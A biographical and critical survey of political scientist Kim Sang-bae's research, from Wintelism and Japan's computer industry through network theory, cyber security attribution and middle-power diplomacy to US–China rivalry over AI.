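# Kim Sang-bae: career and work on technology and world politics

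## Education and early research on the computer industry, 1989–2003

Kim Sang-bae (김상배), who publishes in English as Sangbae Kim, is a professor of political science and international relations at Seoul National University. A roboticist at MIT has the same romanised name but is a different person. The Cipher Brief, an American outlet on national security, lists Kim's research interests as cyber security, digital diplomacy, the rivalry between the United States and China in information technology, and South Korea's diplomacy as a middle power, a state that can influence the international order but can't set it alone. Kim's work is relevant to artificial intelligence because Kim studies how control over a technology turns into power over the companies and states that depend on it, starting with the personal computer.

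Kim received a bachelor's degree (1989) and a master's degree (1991) in international relations from Seoul National University, and a doctorate in political science from Indiana University (2000), according to the slides of a lecture to a software industry conference, *변화하는 국제정치와 디지털 패권의 미래* ("Changing International Politics and the Future of Digital Hegemony") (김, 2024). The dissertation was titled "Wintelism vs. Japan: Standards Competition and Institutional Adjustment in the Global Computer Industry". At Indiana, Kim also began to publish with Jeffrey Hart, a political scientist who had compared the industrial competitiveness of the United States, Japan and Western Europe. One of their conference papers, *The Defense of Intellectual Property Rights in the Global Information Order* (Hart and Kim, 2001), still lists an Indiana address for Kim in February 2001. Articles from 2002 list the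 Korea Information Society Development Institute (KISDI), a state-funded policy institute near Seoul where Kim was a research fellow before joining Seoul National University in 2003.

By the late 1980s, Japanese companies had beaten most of their American competitors in consumer electronics, and many Americans expected the same to happen in personal computers. Instead, Japan became very strong in memory chips, flat screens and disk drives but stayed weak in processors, operating systems and packaged software. Kim's research started from this failed forecast. In *Hardware Institutions for Software Technologies*, Kim (2002) asked why Japan succeeded in one branch of the industry and failed in the other when its policies and institutions for both were much the same.

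### Wintelism

Kim and Hart took the word "Wintelism", a blend of Windows and Intel, from Borrus and Zysman (1997). *Globalization With Borders* used it for a shift in competition away from final assembly and towards a struggle over de facto standards, which are technical specifications that become the norm through market success rather than through an official body. *Explaining the Resurgence of U.S. Competitiveness* (Hart and Kim, 2002) defined it more narrowly as the dominance of an industry by component makers that control its standards, at the expense of the companies that assemble the finished product.

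Companies that supply parts for personal computers can have power over the companies that assemble them. Mainframe companies such as IBM had produced the key components and software themselves and sold everything as one package. A personal computer is modular, so the assembler buys a processor, a disk drive and an operating system from different suppliers, and the parts work together only because they all follow the same interface rules. When IBM launched its PC in 1981, it took the processor from Intel and the operating system from Microsoft. Programmers then wrote for the combination with the most users, and buyers wanted the machine that ran the most programs. Every new maker of IBM-compatible computers competed with IBM but brought more customers to Intel and Microsoft. An assembler could choose its price or its screen, but could not change the processor family or the operating system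 without losing the software its customers wanted.

The two companies also had to keep others from copying the standard. In a chapter for *Information Technologies and Global Politics* (Rosenau and Singh, 2002), Kim and Hart call their solution "open but owned". Anyone may build products that fit the standard, while its owner keeps the legal rights to it. Hart and Kim call the spread of the standard the offensive side of the strategy and intellectual property the defensive side. In a dispute between Intel and the Japanese company NEC, for example, American courts accepted that copyright covers microcode, the low-level instructions built into a processor. A company with a licence for an older Intel chip therefore needed a new licence for the next generation. Constant replacement also helped, since a faster chip needed a new version of Windows to show its speed, and a new version of Windows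 gave people a reason to buy a faster machine.

By the 1990s, assemblers such as IBM, Toshiba, Compaq and Dell were putting "Intel Inside" stickers on nearly identical computers, partly because Intel gave discounts to those that did. Hart and Kim take this as a sign that buyers cared more about compatibility than about the maker's name. They also describe the alliance between Microsoft and Intel as loose, because Microsoft helped Intel's competitor AMD by certifying its processors and Intel kept looking for other operating systems.

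Economists already had explanations for this kind of dominance, such as network effects and customer lock-in. Kim and Hart wanted to explain what it meant for power between states, so they drew on Susan Strange, a scholar of international political economy. Strange distinguished power over another actor within a given relationship from structural power, "the power to decide how things shall be done". She had not discussed technical standards, but Kim and Hart argue in their chapter in Rosenau and Singh that standards are a form of structural power, because any company that entered the PC business had to accept Intel's and Microsoft's specifications.

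This argument is convincing about companies but less so about states, because the dominance of two American companies is not the same as power held by the American government. Hart and Kim connect the two through trade diplomacy. Washington pressed other governments to adopt its rules on intellectual property, and Japan agreed to protect original chip designs for ten years, in line with American practice. This shows a government working for its companies, but these early papers mostly do not address whether the companies' position gave the government anything in return.

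### Matching institutions to a technology

Kim borrowed a framework from the political scientist Herbert Kitschelt to explain why the United States produced Wintelism and Japan did not. Kitschelt had argued in 1991 that two properties of a technology influence which form of industrial organisation suits it.

One is coupling, or how closely the steps of production depend on each other in space and time. In a steelworks, the steps must happen in order at one site, and a fault in one spreads quickly to the next. Tight coupling therefore needs central supervision, and usually large plants and a lot of capital. When coupling is loose, different companies can carry out the steps in different places and in almost any order, and a mistake in one component does little harm to the others.

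The other property is the complexity of the interaction between the steps. In a linear process, each stage hands its result to the next, so a central office can oversee the whole and engineers can plan improvements years ahead. In a complex process, the stages keep affecting one another. Designers of an operating system, for example, learn from coders, testers and users what they should have designed, and a central office would receive more information than it could handle. Nobody can predict the time, the cost or the result, and progress comes by trial and error.

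In *Technological Capacity as Fitness* (2001), Kim and Hart extended Kitschelt's scheme to six kinds of technology and matched each with a structure for companies and for the state. In a vertical industry, one company makes most of what goes into its product, while in a horizontal one, specialised companies each supply one layer. A networked industry, such as Japan's groups of allied companies (*keiretsu*), falls between the two. An interventionist state directs the economy, a regulatory state mainly corrects market failures, and a developmental state works with business to build up chosen industries.

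| Examples | Coupling | Complexity | Companies | State | Leading country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textiles, light machine tools | Loose | Low | Horizontal | Regulatory | Britain |
| Iron, steel, railways | Tight | Low | Vertical | Interventionist | Germany |
| Cars, chemicals | Fairly tight | Moderately low | Networked or vertical | Developmental or interventionist | United States |
| Nuclear power, aerospace | Tight | High | Vertical | Interventionist | United States |
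| Memory chips, flat screens | Fairly tight | Moderately low | Networked or vertical | Developmental or interventionist, with a smaller role | Japan |
| Software, processors, biotechnology | Loose | High | Horizontal | Regulatory | United States |

Kim uses "technological fitness" to mean a country's ability to adjust its institutions to what a new technology requires. Kim and Hart also use the term for the match between institutions and technology, which can arise by luck when a new technology suits a country's existing institutions.

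One weakness of the scheme is that the structures for companies and states depend almost entirely on coupling, while complexity makes little difference. In the table, textiles and software get the same prescription although they are far apart in complexity. Kim and Hart partly address this by adding that software also needs venture capital, universities and research centres. The scheme also fits the United States awkwardly. The country leads in three kinds of technology that supposedly call for different kinds of state, although Kim and Hart elsewhere treat it as a regulatory state. They answer that a country able to run several arrangements side by side has a great advantage. This is plausible, but it makes "national institutions" a much looser idea than the table suggests.

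### Japan's computer industry

The article on Japan uses coupling to explain which companies do well, but it relies more on complexity, which explains whether a ministry can plan.

Hardware suited Japan on both counts. Building a new generation of chip plants every four or five years was expensive, but members of a *keiretsu* could get capital from their group and sell to its other members. Hardware also improved in small steps, which Japanese manufacturers were good at. They put liquid crystal displays into pocket calculators first and later into televisions, notebook computers and camcorders. Because the direction of progress was fairly predictable, the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) could pick a target and expect it to still matter years later. Its joint research project on very large-scale integrated circuits ran from 1976 to 1979.

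MITI used the same method for computing in the 1980s, with the Supercomputer Project (1981–89), the Fifth Generation Computer Project (1982–91) and Sigma (1985–90), which aimed to make software production more efficient. By Kim's account, none came close to its goals. The consortia were still trying to beat IBM's mainframes while the market moved to cheap standard PCs with packaged software, and plans of five to ten years were too slow for such an unpredictable field. Companies joined reluctantly, under pressure from the ministry. The large manufacturers were also at a disadvantage because they made many kinds of products and had to compete with American companies that specialized in one.

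The market figures in the article show how Japan lost control of its own standard. Early PCs built for the world market handled Japanese characters badly, so Japanese companies designed their own machines, incompatible with the global standard and with each other. This protected them at home but made their computers hard to sell abroad. About 80 per cent of Japan's PC production in the 1990s went to the domestic market, where NEC's PC-98 series was dominant. In the early 1990s, IBM Japan released DOS/V, an operating system that let ordinary IBM-compatible machines process Japanese well, and Compaq entered the market with low prices. Fujitsu switched to the IBM-compatible standard in 1993, and Seiko Epson, which had been cloning NEC's machines, followed in 1994. NEC's share of the Japanese market fell from 52 per cent in 1992 to 29.9 per cent in 1997, when it gave up its own standard.

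NEC probably sold more computers in 1997 than in 1992, because production for the Japanese market almost quadrupled, from 1.8 to 6.9 million machines. Fujitsu gained the most market share, rising from 8 to 23.6 per cent. American assemblers did not take over, and Apple's share was lower in 1997 than in 1992. But control of the parts inside the computers did change. Intel held 83.4 per cent of the microprocessor market in 1996, and Microsoft held 80.1 per cent of the operating system market in 1995. Japan's share of world packaged software had been under 10 per cent in 1993. This is good evidence for Wintelism as Hart and Kim defined it, and better evidence than if American computers had simply driven out Japanese ones.

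The American outcome in the comparison was partly accidental. Antitrust pressure from the Justice Department pushed IBM to announce in 1969 that it would sell software separately from hardware. This opened the way for independent suppliers, including Microsoft, whose rise nobody had planned. Hart and Kim conclude that the United States did not have to change its institutions much to suit the PC, whereas Japan would have had to change its education system, its antitrust enforcement and the governance of its financial sector.

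### Rival explanations and institutional inertia

Most political economists of the time explained competitiveness by national institutions, and attributed Japan's success to its developmental state and its *keiretsu*. Kim objected that these institutions alone cannot explain opposite results in the same country.

Glenn Fong offered a better rival explanation in 1998, arguing that Japan's position had changed. Institutions built for catching up are useful while there is a leader to imitate, and by the mid-1980s Japan had reached the frontier in many technologies. Kim accepts that this happened but points out that computing shifted from hardware to software at about the same time, so the two causes are easy to confuse. Comparing sectors can separate them, because if Japan's new position were the main cause, hardware should have suffered as well as software. The logic is sound, though Kim tests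 only half of it with numbers. He gives market shares for PCs, processors, operating systems and packaged software, but not for memory chips or flat screens, where he takes Japan's success as known.

Other scholars described much the same industry but explained it differently. The economist Hajime Oniki (鬼木, in *Personal Computer 산업의 경제분석(Ⅱ)*, "An Economic Analysis of the Personal Computer Industry") also contrasts an American industry divided into layers with a Japanese one divided by manufacturer. Oniki emphasizes the effect on competition, arguing that many American companies competed in each layer, while in Japan each manufacturer's system formed a market with one or two sellers, which kept prices high and dispersed development talent. This explanation does not depend on a theory of coupling and complexity, and Kim's article does little to rule it out. Dedrick and Kraemer (2008), in *Globalization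 of Innovation*, later confirmed that the PC industry was a global network of independent suppliers, but named the design of the original IBM PC as the key factor behind it.

Kim's own theory, technological fitness, was also incomplete, because it identified what a country must change but did not explain why a country that knew this would fail to do it. On Kim's account, Japan's trouble was a bad match between its institutions and the technology, and Japan did try to change the institutions. From the early 1990s the government loosened regulation, MITI recognised that software was Japan's weakest sector and unlike the industries it had promoted before, and the large manufacturers began to restructure. By the late 1990s this had still not been enough.

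So Kim added institutional inertia to his explanation. Past success had left Japan with ideas, interests and institutions that kept the old arrangement in place. Large companies avoided risk and kept newcomers out of the domestic market, so Japan had almost no American-style start-ups. Competition policy, intellectual property rules and capital markets all favoured big established companies, and schools, employers and universities trained people for manufacturing. Song (宋, 1995) had already written in *일본 컴퓨터산업의 구조적 특성과 변화* ("Structural Characteristics and Changes of the Japanese Computer Industry") that the conditions of Japan's success in chasing IBM had become obstacles to its development. Kim's contribution was to connect this inertia to a theory of what the new technology required.

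Adding inertia to the theory brings back national institutions, which Kim had found inadequate as an explanation, as the reason adjustment fails. It also makes the theory harder to refute, because any success can be attributed to fitness and any failure to inertia. The theory would be easier to test if Kim and Hart specified in advance how much inertia prevents adjustment. They do this to a small extent by suggesting that war or a sudden change in a country's international position can force a break with past practice that ordinary reform does not achieve.

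Kim returned to the subject in a 2007 Korean book, *정보화시대의 표준경쟁* ("Standards Competition in the Information Age"), whose subtitle names Wintelism and Japan's computer industry. Kim later treated Wintelism as the first stage in a longer history of software dominance. The 2002 article had already noted that the PC era was giving way to an internet era, and had left open whether a theory based on two component makers would still apply.

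## Seoul National University, network theory and cyber security, 2003–2018

Kim joined the Department of International Relations at Seoul National University in 2003, initially as a fund professor (기금교수). That August, in *글로벌 IT전략과 디지털 외교전략* ("Global IT Strategy and Digital Diplomacy Strategy") (Kim, 2003), he turned from competition between computer industries to the rules that governments write jointly.

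The occasion was the World Summit on the Information Society, a United Nations meeting planned for Geneva in December 2003 and Tunisia in 2005. It was the first summit of world leaders to deal only with information technology. Until the late 1990s, Kim writes, a government's IT strategy meant building its own industry and infrastructure to beat foreign competitors. Now governments also had to cooperate, or at least compete through cooperation. South Korea was good at the older strategy, with competitive mobile phones and some of the world's highest broadband use, but it had hardly taken part in making international rules.

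Kim called the missing part "digital diplomacy" and described technology, information and knowledge as a third field of diplomacy, after security and trade. In the article, he criticised the foreign ministry for connecting some 130 embassies and consulates in a project separate from the national e-government programme. He also criticised the government for boasting of that programme without having a decent English website or brochure about it. He proposed a temporary "virtual agency" in which officials from several ministries would work with researchers, companies and civic groups.

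At the end of the article, Kim warned that Korea, which had reacted slowly to modern science and technology in the late nineteenth century and become a colony, could be similarly slow to respond to the "standards of civilisation" of the twenty-first. This stretches the idea of a standard considerably, because Intel could enforce its specifications on customers who needed compatible machines, but a UN summit can't enforce anything that the major states reject. Twenty years later, Kim was much less hopeful and doubted that representatives of some 190 countries could settle cyber security by agreement.

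### A network theory of world politics

In the 2003 article, networks are mainly a way to organise policy. Kim then made them the basis of a general theory in *정보혁명과 권력변환* ("The Information Revolution and the Transformation of Power", 2010) and *아라크네의 국제정치학* ("Arachne's International Politics", 2014). In Greek myth, Athena turned the weaver Arachne into a spider.

The theory challenges realism, which explains world politics as a competition for power among states with no government above them. Realists usually measure power by what a state has, such as soldiers, money and territory. Kim argues that a state's connections also matter and can give it more influence than its size alone would.

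At its simplest, a network is a set of actors and the ties between them. Kim combines three bodies of research that use the word in different ways. Social network theorists map the ties and study how an actor's position among them affects what the actor can do. Researchers on organisations use "network" for a form of cooperation with less command than a hierarchy and longer-lasting ties than a market. Actor-network theory, which Michel Callon and Bruno Latour developed, is about how people and things are brought and kept together, and it counts things such as machines as actors. Kim considers this combination more comprehensive than the work of other international relations scholars, who rely mainly on social network theory. Combining the three also makes his theory harder to test, because a state can be a point in a network, a network itself or the builder of one.

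The clearest example of network power involves what the sociologist Ronald Burt called a structural hole, a gap between two groups with no direct ties. Suppose one country has good relations with two others that don't talk to each other. It hears from both and can decide what to pass on, and each needs it to reach the other. Kim calls this positional power. A country can have it without the largest army or economy of the three, but loses it once the other two start talking directly. A second source of network power is what Callon called translation, getting others to accept your definition of a problem and a role in your solution.

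Kim uses "network state" to mean a state that acts through its ties with other states and with non-state actors such as companies, experts and civic groups. Kim's 2024 slides still present the theory as a set of shifts, from resource power to network power and from the nation state to the network state. Kim calls relations between network states *망제정치* ("inter-network politics"), a word formed by taking the Korean word for international politics and replacing the character for "nation" with the one for "net". The same word appears in *지식네트워크의 세계정치* ("The Global Politics of Knowledge Networks"), a 2008 article on networks of knowledge as new actors in world politics. Seoul National University's repository lists no author for that article, and the shared word is not enough to credit it to Kim.

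Kim's 2007 article on the Korean Wave, the spread of South Korean television dramas, pop music and films across East Asia, is an early application of network theory. Kim wanted to look beyond individual hits and flops and treat the Wave as a case of soft power, or influence through attraction. Kim also discusses online games and internet communities, and asks what part the state should have in building cultural networks in the region. The Wave is a good example of a network state at work, because a government can't control foreign tastes and has to work through companies and audiences. It is a weaker example of network power, because although millions of viewers abroad are a market for Korean producers, they give Seoul diplomatic influence only if their liking for Korea changes what their own governments do.

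The main difficulty with the theory is that position and resources are hard to separate. The United States is at the centre of many networks partly because it has a huge market and a powerful military, so its network power may just reflect its resources. Supporting the theory therefore requires cases in which a state with modest resources gets its way because of its position in a network. Kim's later work gives more weight to resources. A 2026 article by Kim and a co-author places strengthening a country's own capabilities alongside using networks.

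### Virtual spear and mesh shield

Cyber security suited the theory well because the conflict happens in computer networks. Kim's main book on it is *버추얼 창과 그물망 방패* ("Virtual Spear and Mesh Shield", 2018). The clearest account of its argument in English is a lecture in *The Evolution of Cyber Security* (Kim 2023). The book's title plays on an old Chinese story about a merchant who sells a spear that can pierce any shield and a shield that can stop any spear. In Kim's version, the spears are invisible and very numerous, and the shield is a net full of holes.

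Kim argues that the internet's structure favours attack over defence. The internet has many gaps, and an attacker needs to find only one that the defender has missed. Attackers also take a risk, because an attack can spread through the network and come back "like a boomerang".

Kim's examples suggest that this advantage is greater for breaking in and stealing than for destroying things. The slides for the lecture describe the 2014 attack on Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, the company that runs South Korea's reactors. On 9 December the attackers sent employees malware from an email account in a retired colleague's name. They later published confidential documents in four batches and threatened to destroy the plants unless the company shut them down by 25 December. The deadline passed and nothing happened. Kim treats the case mainly as psychological warfare, which seems right, but the defences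 also protected what mattered most, the reactors. Kim also notes that the attacks on Ukrainian websites just before Russia's invasion in 2022 did not seem to cause much damage.

It is also hard to work out who is responsible, because an attacker can work through other people's computers in many countries. For example, the July 2009 attack on South Korean and American websites used 435 servers in 61 countries and about 270,000 hijacked PCs. Kim's slides list the evidence that South Korean authorities gave for blaming North Korea for this and five later attacks.

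| Attack | Targets | Evidence | Announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 July 2009 | 23 sites, including the presidential office and the US Treasury | Internet address used by North Korea's communications ministry | October 2009 |
| 4 March 2011 | Websites of government bodies and banks | Same method as in 2009 | April 2011 |
| 12 April 2011 | Nonghyup, a bank | Address once used by North Korea's military intelligence agency | May 2011 |
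| 9 June 2012 | *JoongAng Ilbo*, a newspaper | Addresses that a North Korean telecoms company rented from a Chinese one | January 2013 |
| 20 March 2013 | Broadcasters and banks | Addresses and methods similar to 2009 | April 2013 |
| 25 June 2013 | Presidential office, media companies, parties | North Korean address; same method as in March | July 2013 |

Several of these findings depend on earlier ones. Investigators linked the March 2011 attack to the one in 2009, and the June 2013 attack to the one in March 2013, which they had also compared with the 2009 attack. A mistake about the first attack could have carried over into the later findings, although most of those also cite internet addresses. The announcements took three weeks to seven months, which is a long time for a government that wants to retaliate.

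Kim concludes that the story about who attacked, and how, becomes part of the contest. Scholars call this securitisation, in which leaders turn an issue into a security threat partly by how they talk about it. But Kim goes too far in saying that nobody can strictly establish cause and effect in such a complex network. By Kim's own account, the US Justice Department charged three named North Korean intelligence officers in December 2020. An indictment isn't proof, but it shows that attribution depends partly on how good a country's intelligence is, which makes attribution a form of resource power.

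Following actor-network theory, Kim counts viruses, ransomware and Stuxnet, the malware used against Iran's nuclear programme, as "non-human actors". Malicious code can have effects that its makers did not plan and do not control. One can accept this without treating the code as an actor, since a badly aimed artillery shell also has effects that nobody planned.

More importantly, private actors such as hackers and criminal groups carry out many attacks, sometimes for a government and sometimes for money, so the victim may not know whether it faces a crime or an act of war. Private actors also help with defence. Kim notes that in Ukraine, volunteer hackers joined the fighting and companies such as SpaceX and Microsoft helped the government. The involvement of private actors makes agreements between governments less reliable. In 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed to limit cyber attacks,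 but Kim says that such promises do not stop attacks. Governments still have some influence over hackers, however. In his slides, Kim mentions reports of some progress against REvil, a Russian ransomware group, after the American and Russian presidents discussed the problem in 2021.

### Complex geopolitics

Classical geopolitics is the study of how territory and location affect the power of states. Kim thinks it is still necessary for understanding cyber security, because many attacks follow old rivalries, such as Russia's with Estonia in 2007 and with Georgia in 2008. But Kim also thinks it leaves out too much, and in complex geopolitics (복합지정학) tries to combine it with what the lecture describes as the special features of cyber attacks: network structure, technology, non-state actors and security discourse.

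The lecture also borrows the idea of emergence from complexity theory, where many small interactions produce a new pattern that nobody designed. Kim uses the term "emerging security" (신흥안보) for dangers that begin small, grow, become linked to other issues and end as conflicts between states. The 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, which grew from a break-in at a film studio into a dispute between two governments, is an example. Hackers broke into Sony's systems after it made a comedy about the assassination of Kim Jong-un. The FBI blamed North Korea on 19 December, and two days later Obama promised a proportional response. North Korea's websites and mobile network had trouble in the same period, and in 2015 Washington imposed sanctions. Kim only asks whether this was a "cyber war" between the two countries, so the attribution problem applies to the American side too.

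Kim's main concern about the Korean peninsula is the link between cyber attacks and nuclear weapons. After North Korea's third nuclear test in 2013, the Obama administration set up a programme called "left of launch" to disrupt missiles before or just after take-off. Kim notes in the slides that North Korean launches then failed unusually often. This is suggestive but weak evidence that the programme worked, since *The Times* of London, which Kim cites, attributed some of the failures to defects in the missiles. Kim also suggests that cyber weapons could change an international order built around the nuclear powers, but doesn't explain in the lecture how they would offset a nuclear arsenal.

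Other Korean researchers have taken the opposite approach. Kim Dong-hyun and colleagues (2022) apply Rimland theory to cyberspace. This classical doctrine holds that control of the coastal belt around Eurasia is the key to world power. They defend a single, simple framework for physical and digital space and use it to propose defences against North Korean attacks from inside and outside an organisation. An advantage of such a simple theory is that it can be clearly wrong. Complex geopolitics allows for so many causes that almost any event fits it, so it works better as a checklist for analysts than as a theory that predicts what states will do.

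### A middle power among four neighbours

South Korean officials have described their country as a middle power since about 2008. *Rethinking Middle Power as Identity* quotes a former foreign minister, Yun Byung-se, calling the country a "regime designer, good coordinator, and bridge". Most research on middle powers had started from a country's attributes, such as its wealth or its support for international institutions. Kim objects that these attributes don't show what a government should do in a particular situation, because that depends on the country's position relative to others. Kim and the political scientist Seungjoo Lee later edited a book on South Korea's choices (Lee and Kim, 2022).

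Kim (2017), in *사이버 안보의 주변4망(網)과 한국* ("Four Neighbouring Network-States and South Korea in Cyber Security"), applies this to the United States, China, Japan and Russia. Koreans traditionally call these countries the "four powers" around the peninsula, but Kim calls them the "four nets" because the relations between them matter more for cyber security than their individual capabilities. They compete at three levels. In Northeast Asia, the United States and China compete for leadership. In the wider region, an Asia-Pacific framework for cooperation, which includes the United States, competes with an East Asian one. At the global level, Western and non-Western states disagree about rules, for example whether existing international law is enough or cyberspace needs a new binding agreement.

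Kim describes three main options for a middle power. It can broker between the camps, gather like-minded states into a coalition, or complement the existing order with its own proposals. These options can conflict because, for example, a country that joins a coalition of democracies becomes less credible as a broker with China and Russia.

The main question is whether being between great powers gives South Korea influence or exposes it to pressure from both sides. *South Korea's Difficult Path as a Middle Power in International Cyber Politics*, published around 2015 by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, addresses this question without referring to Kim's theory. South Korea hosted an international conference on cyberspace in 2013 and a major meeting of the UN's telecommunications agency in 2014, and took part in UN expert talks on cyber security. According to the article,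 however, it is difficult to identify what all this activity achieved, as relations between the major powers worsened in the same years.

CFR gives two main reasons. North Korean attacks dominate Seoul's agenda and draw attention to its weaknesses, and South Korea depends on the United States for its defence, so other countries doubt its independence. Seoul had not ratified the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which the United States supported, and did not join the United States in rejecting new telecommunication rules in 2012, but these differences with Washington did not improve its standing with China or Russia.

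Kim's concepts explain this result quite well. A broker profits from a structural hole, but there was none between Washington and Beijing, whose presidents negotiated directly in 2015. A broker must also be acceptable to both sides, and South Korea depends on its military alliance with the United States. A country's central location on a map therefore does not necessarily give it a central position in a network. On this evidence, South Korea's position brought it more pressure than influence, at least in the largest disputes. The theory still holds, but it offers much less support for the hope that South Korea can act as a bridge.

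Some scholars put more weight on what South Korea does with its position. *South Korea's Middle Power Diplomacy* (2016) attributes a lack of direction largely to a poor choice of issues, and recommends choosing issues and partners together. Saeme Kim's *A Principled Middle Power Diplomacy Approach for South Korea* (2021) argues for a policy based on rules and values, which would make Seoul more predictable but less neutral. Jo (2025), the most optimistic, proposes Songdo, a district of Incheon, as a regional hub for responding to cyber incidents. This is more realistic than mediating between Washington and Beijing, because even rival states can benefit from early warning about the same malware, though China would still have to trust a hub in a US ally.

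## US–China rivalry and artificial intelligence, 2018–2026

In the late 2010s, Kim shifted from studying attacks on computer networks to studying competition over the technologies behind them. *4차 산업혁명의 국제정치학* ("International Politics of the Fourth Industrial Revolution") compared what Germany, the United States, Japan and China meant by that phrase, a popular label for the spread of AI, big data and connected machines through the economy. The article is undated in the university's repository, but it was probably published in 2017 or 2018, since it appeared in volume 28 of a journal whose volume 25 came out in December 2016.

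Kim found that each government described a revolution it was well placed to win. The American version centred on cloud computing, software and AI, where private American companies were already ahead. Germany and Japan gave the state a larger role and hoped to renew their strength in manufacturing. China was growing fast in both areas and did not commit to either version. Kim calls this "frame competition", in which countries promote the picture of the future that suits them. By 2024, Kim expected AI to be the main field of digital rivalry, which is close to the American version. But the United States also had the strongest software companies, so it's hard to say whether its framing made any difference.

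According to the CV in his slides for the December 2024 lecture, Kim had directed Seoul National University's centre for research on future warfare (미래전연구센터) since 2019 and was president of the Korean Association of International Studies in 2022. Since 2023 he had been president of both the Korean Association of Cybersecurity Studies (한국사이버안보학회) and 정보세계정치학회, a society for the study of information and world politics. An author's note from January 2023 also lists Kim as director of an "Institute of International Studies" at the university, which could be a separate post or a loose translation of the centre's name.

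### Technology, standards and appeal

Kim's main book on the rivalry is *미중 디지털 패권경쟁* ("US–China Digital Hegemonic Competition", 2022), which applies complex geopolitics to technology, security and power. Kim's framework divides the competition into three levels, which are technology, standards and appeal (매력). In technology, countries compete to make better chips, networks and software. In standards, they compete over whose specifications and platforms others must build on, as in Kim's early work on Intel and Microsoft. In appeal, they compete to offer what users and other states want. Kim connects standards and appeal with social media, streaming and online shopping, which grew quickly when the pandemic kept people at home.

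Kim had used a similar scheme in an earlier article, *표준 경쟁으로 보는 세계패권 경쟁* ("Global Hegemonic Competition Seen as Standards Competition"), which stretched the word "standard" to cover technology, institutions and ideas. Separating appeal from standards is an improvement, because nobody has to adopt a political idea the way PC makers had to adopt Intel's specifications.

The dispute over Huawei, a Chinese maker of equipment for 5G mobile networks, involved all three levels. Huawei was strong in the technology, and 5G was also a standard on which many other products would depend. In the late 2010s, American officials argued that the equipment could contain back doors, hidden ways for China to get into other countries' networks, and the US government restricted trade with the company. Kim compares this with American worries in the 1990s about the military uses of Japanese chips and quiet-submarine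 technology. The worry about Huawei went further because a phone network needs software updates from its supplier for years. A missile maker can test a foreign chip before using it, but the buyer of a network also has to trust what the supplier will do later.

Other countries therefore had to decide whom to trust. In the 2023 lecture on cyber security, Kim writes that the United States pressed Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom to ban Huawei's products. In 2020 the Trump administration promoted a "Clean Network" without Chinese suppliers, and China responded with its own initiative on data security. Kim thinks cooperation between the United States and its partners weakened in places but generally held.

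This is better evidence for the importance of alliances than for appeal. All four countries share intelligence with the United States and had reason to go along with it even if Huawei's offer was more attractive. Countries that don't depend on Washington for their security would be a better test of appeal.

The dispute meant that buying 5G equipment could become a diplomatic choice for South Korea. Kim mentions similar later problems with chips, batteries and urea solution, which diesel lorries need and which South Korea bought mostly from China. He also asks how an "AI crisis" like the Huawei one would affect the country.

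Kim attributes American strength to both openness and blockade. When American companies let others build on their software, foreign developers improve it and come to rely on it. In 2021, for example, about 10 per cent of the users of GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing site, were Chinese. Being at the centre of the network also lets the United States cut others off, for example by restricting chip exports. Kim's account fills a gap in the early work on Wintelism by explaining how a government can use export controls to turn its companies' position into power over another state.

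But openness and blockade work against each other. Chinese companies had learned by joining the American ecosystem, and sanctions gave them a reason to build their own. Kim calls this the "reverse effect of blockade". In 2024 he judged that China led in quantity and the United States in quality, and he left open whether China could turn quantity into quality. China has largely done so in AI models. Kwon (권, 2026), in *한국 AI 산업의 위상과 도약 과제* ("The Standing of Korea's AI Industry and Its Tasks"), cites Stanford University's AI Index, which put the performance gap between American and Chinese models at 2.7 percentage points in March 2026. The narrow gap is consistent with the reverse effect but doesn't prove it, since Chinese developers might have caught up even faster with free access to American chips.

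### From Windows to AI

In the December 2024 lecture, Kim presents AI as the latest of four stages in the history of software dominance. American companies led each stage and faced mostly Chinese challengers.

| Stage | Leading companies | Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Wintelism | Microsoft, Intel | Linux, including China's Red Flag Linux |
| "Googlearchy" | Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft | China's Great Firewall and its claim to "internet sovereignty" |
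| Android alliance | Google (Android), Apple (iOS) | Huawei's and Xiaomi's phone software; a joint app platform of Chinese phone makers |
| AI | OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon; Nvidia in chips | Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent |

Kim asks whether Nvidia, the leading maker of the processors used for AI, has taken Intel's place. The comparison works well for chips, because Nvidia, like Intel, sells a component that competing companies all need, and developers write software for it because so many others do. It works less well for AI models, because a customer can often send the same request to another company's model, whereas someone who gave up Windows lost the programs that ran on it. Dominance in AI therefore seems to depend less on owning a standard than it did in personal computers, and more on chips, data centres and money.

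Kim divides the AI rivalry into contests over technology, rules and arms. The contest over technology includes national plans, such as China's in 2017 and the United States' in 2019. It also includes competition between closed developers, such as OpenAI and Google, and open ones, such as Meta and Alibaba, which let others download and adapt their models.

In the contest over rules, governments give different reasons for regulating AI, including public safety, economic security, regime stability and military security. Kim argues that conflicting interests lie behind these principles. The United States has objected to Chinese facial recognition and in 2024 passed a law against the Chinese video app TikTok, while China has restricted ChatGPT. The United States works through small groups of allies such as the G7 and the Quad. By Kim's account, it joined the Global Partnership on AI, founded in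 2020, belatedly and to counter China. China prefers the United Nations and BRICS, a group of large non-Western economies, and announced its own initiative on AI governance in October 2023.

The contest over arms covers drones, systems that combine battlefield data, and deepfakes meant to mislead an enemy's population. Kim raises the possibility that AI could replace nuclear weapons as the basis of the international order. In the 2023 lecture, he also warned that an enemy could hack an autonomous weapon and aim it at friendly forces, and that weapons are more likely to malfunction as their software grows larger and more complex, even without an attack. He added that autonomous cyber weapons and AI defences might at some point fight each other without humans. These dangers involve hacked or faulty weapons, rather than an AI system pursuing its own goals.

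Kim treats AI as another case of emerging security, which develops in three steps, from small incidents to linked issues to conflict between states. TikTok fits this pattern quite well. A foreign government has no interest in one person's viewing habits, but it might be interested in the data of many millions of users. The app then became linked to data security and election interference, and eventually became the subject of a dispute between the US and China.

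Kim's three steps describe how a particular use of AI becomes a security issue better than they describe the rivalry over AI as a whole. The steps begin with small problems accumulating, but great powers competed over AI almost from the start, before many everyday problems, such as cheap deepfakes, had appeared. China published its national AI plan five years before ChatGPT came out.

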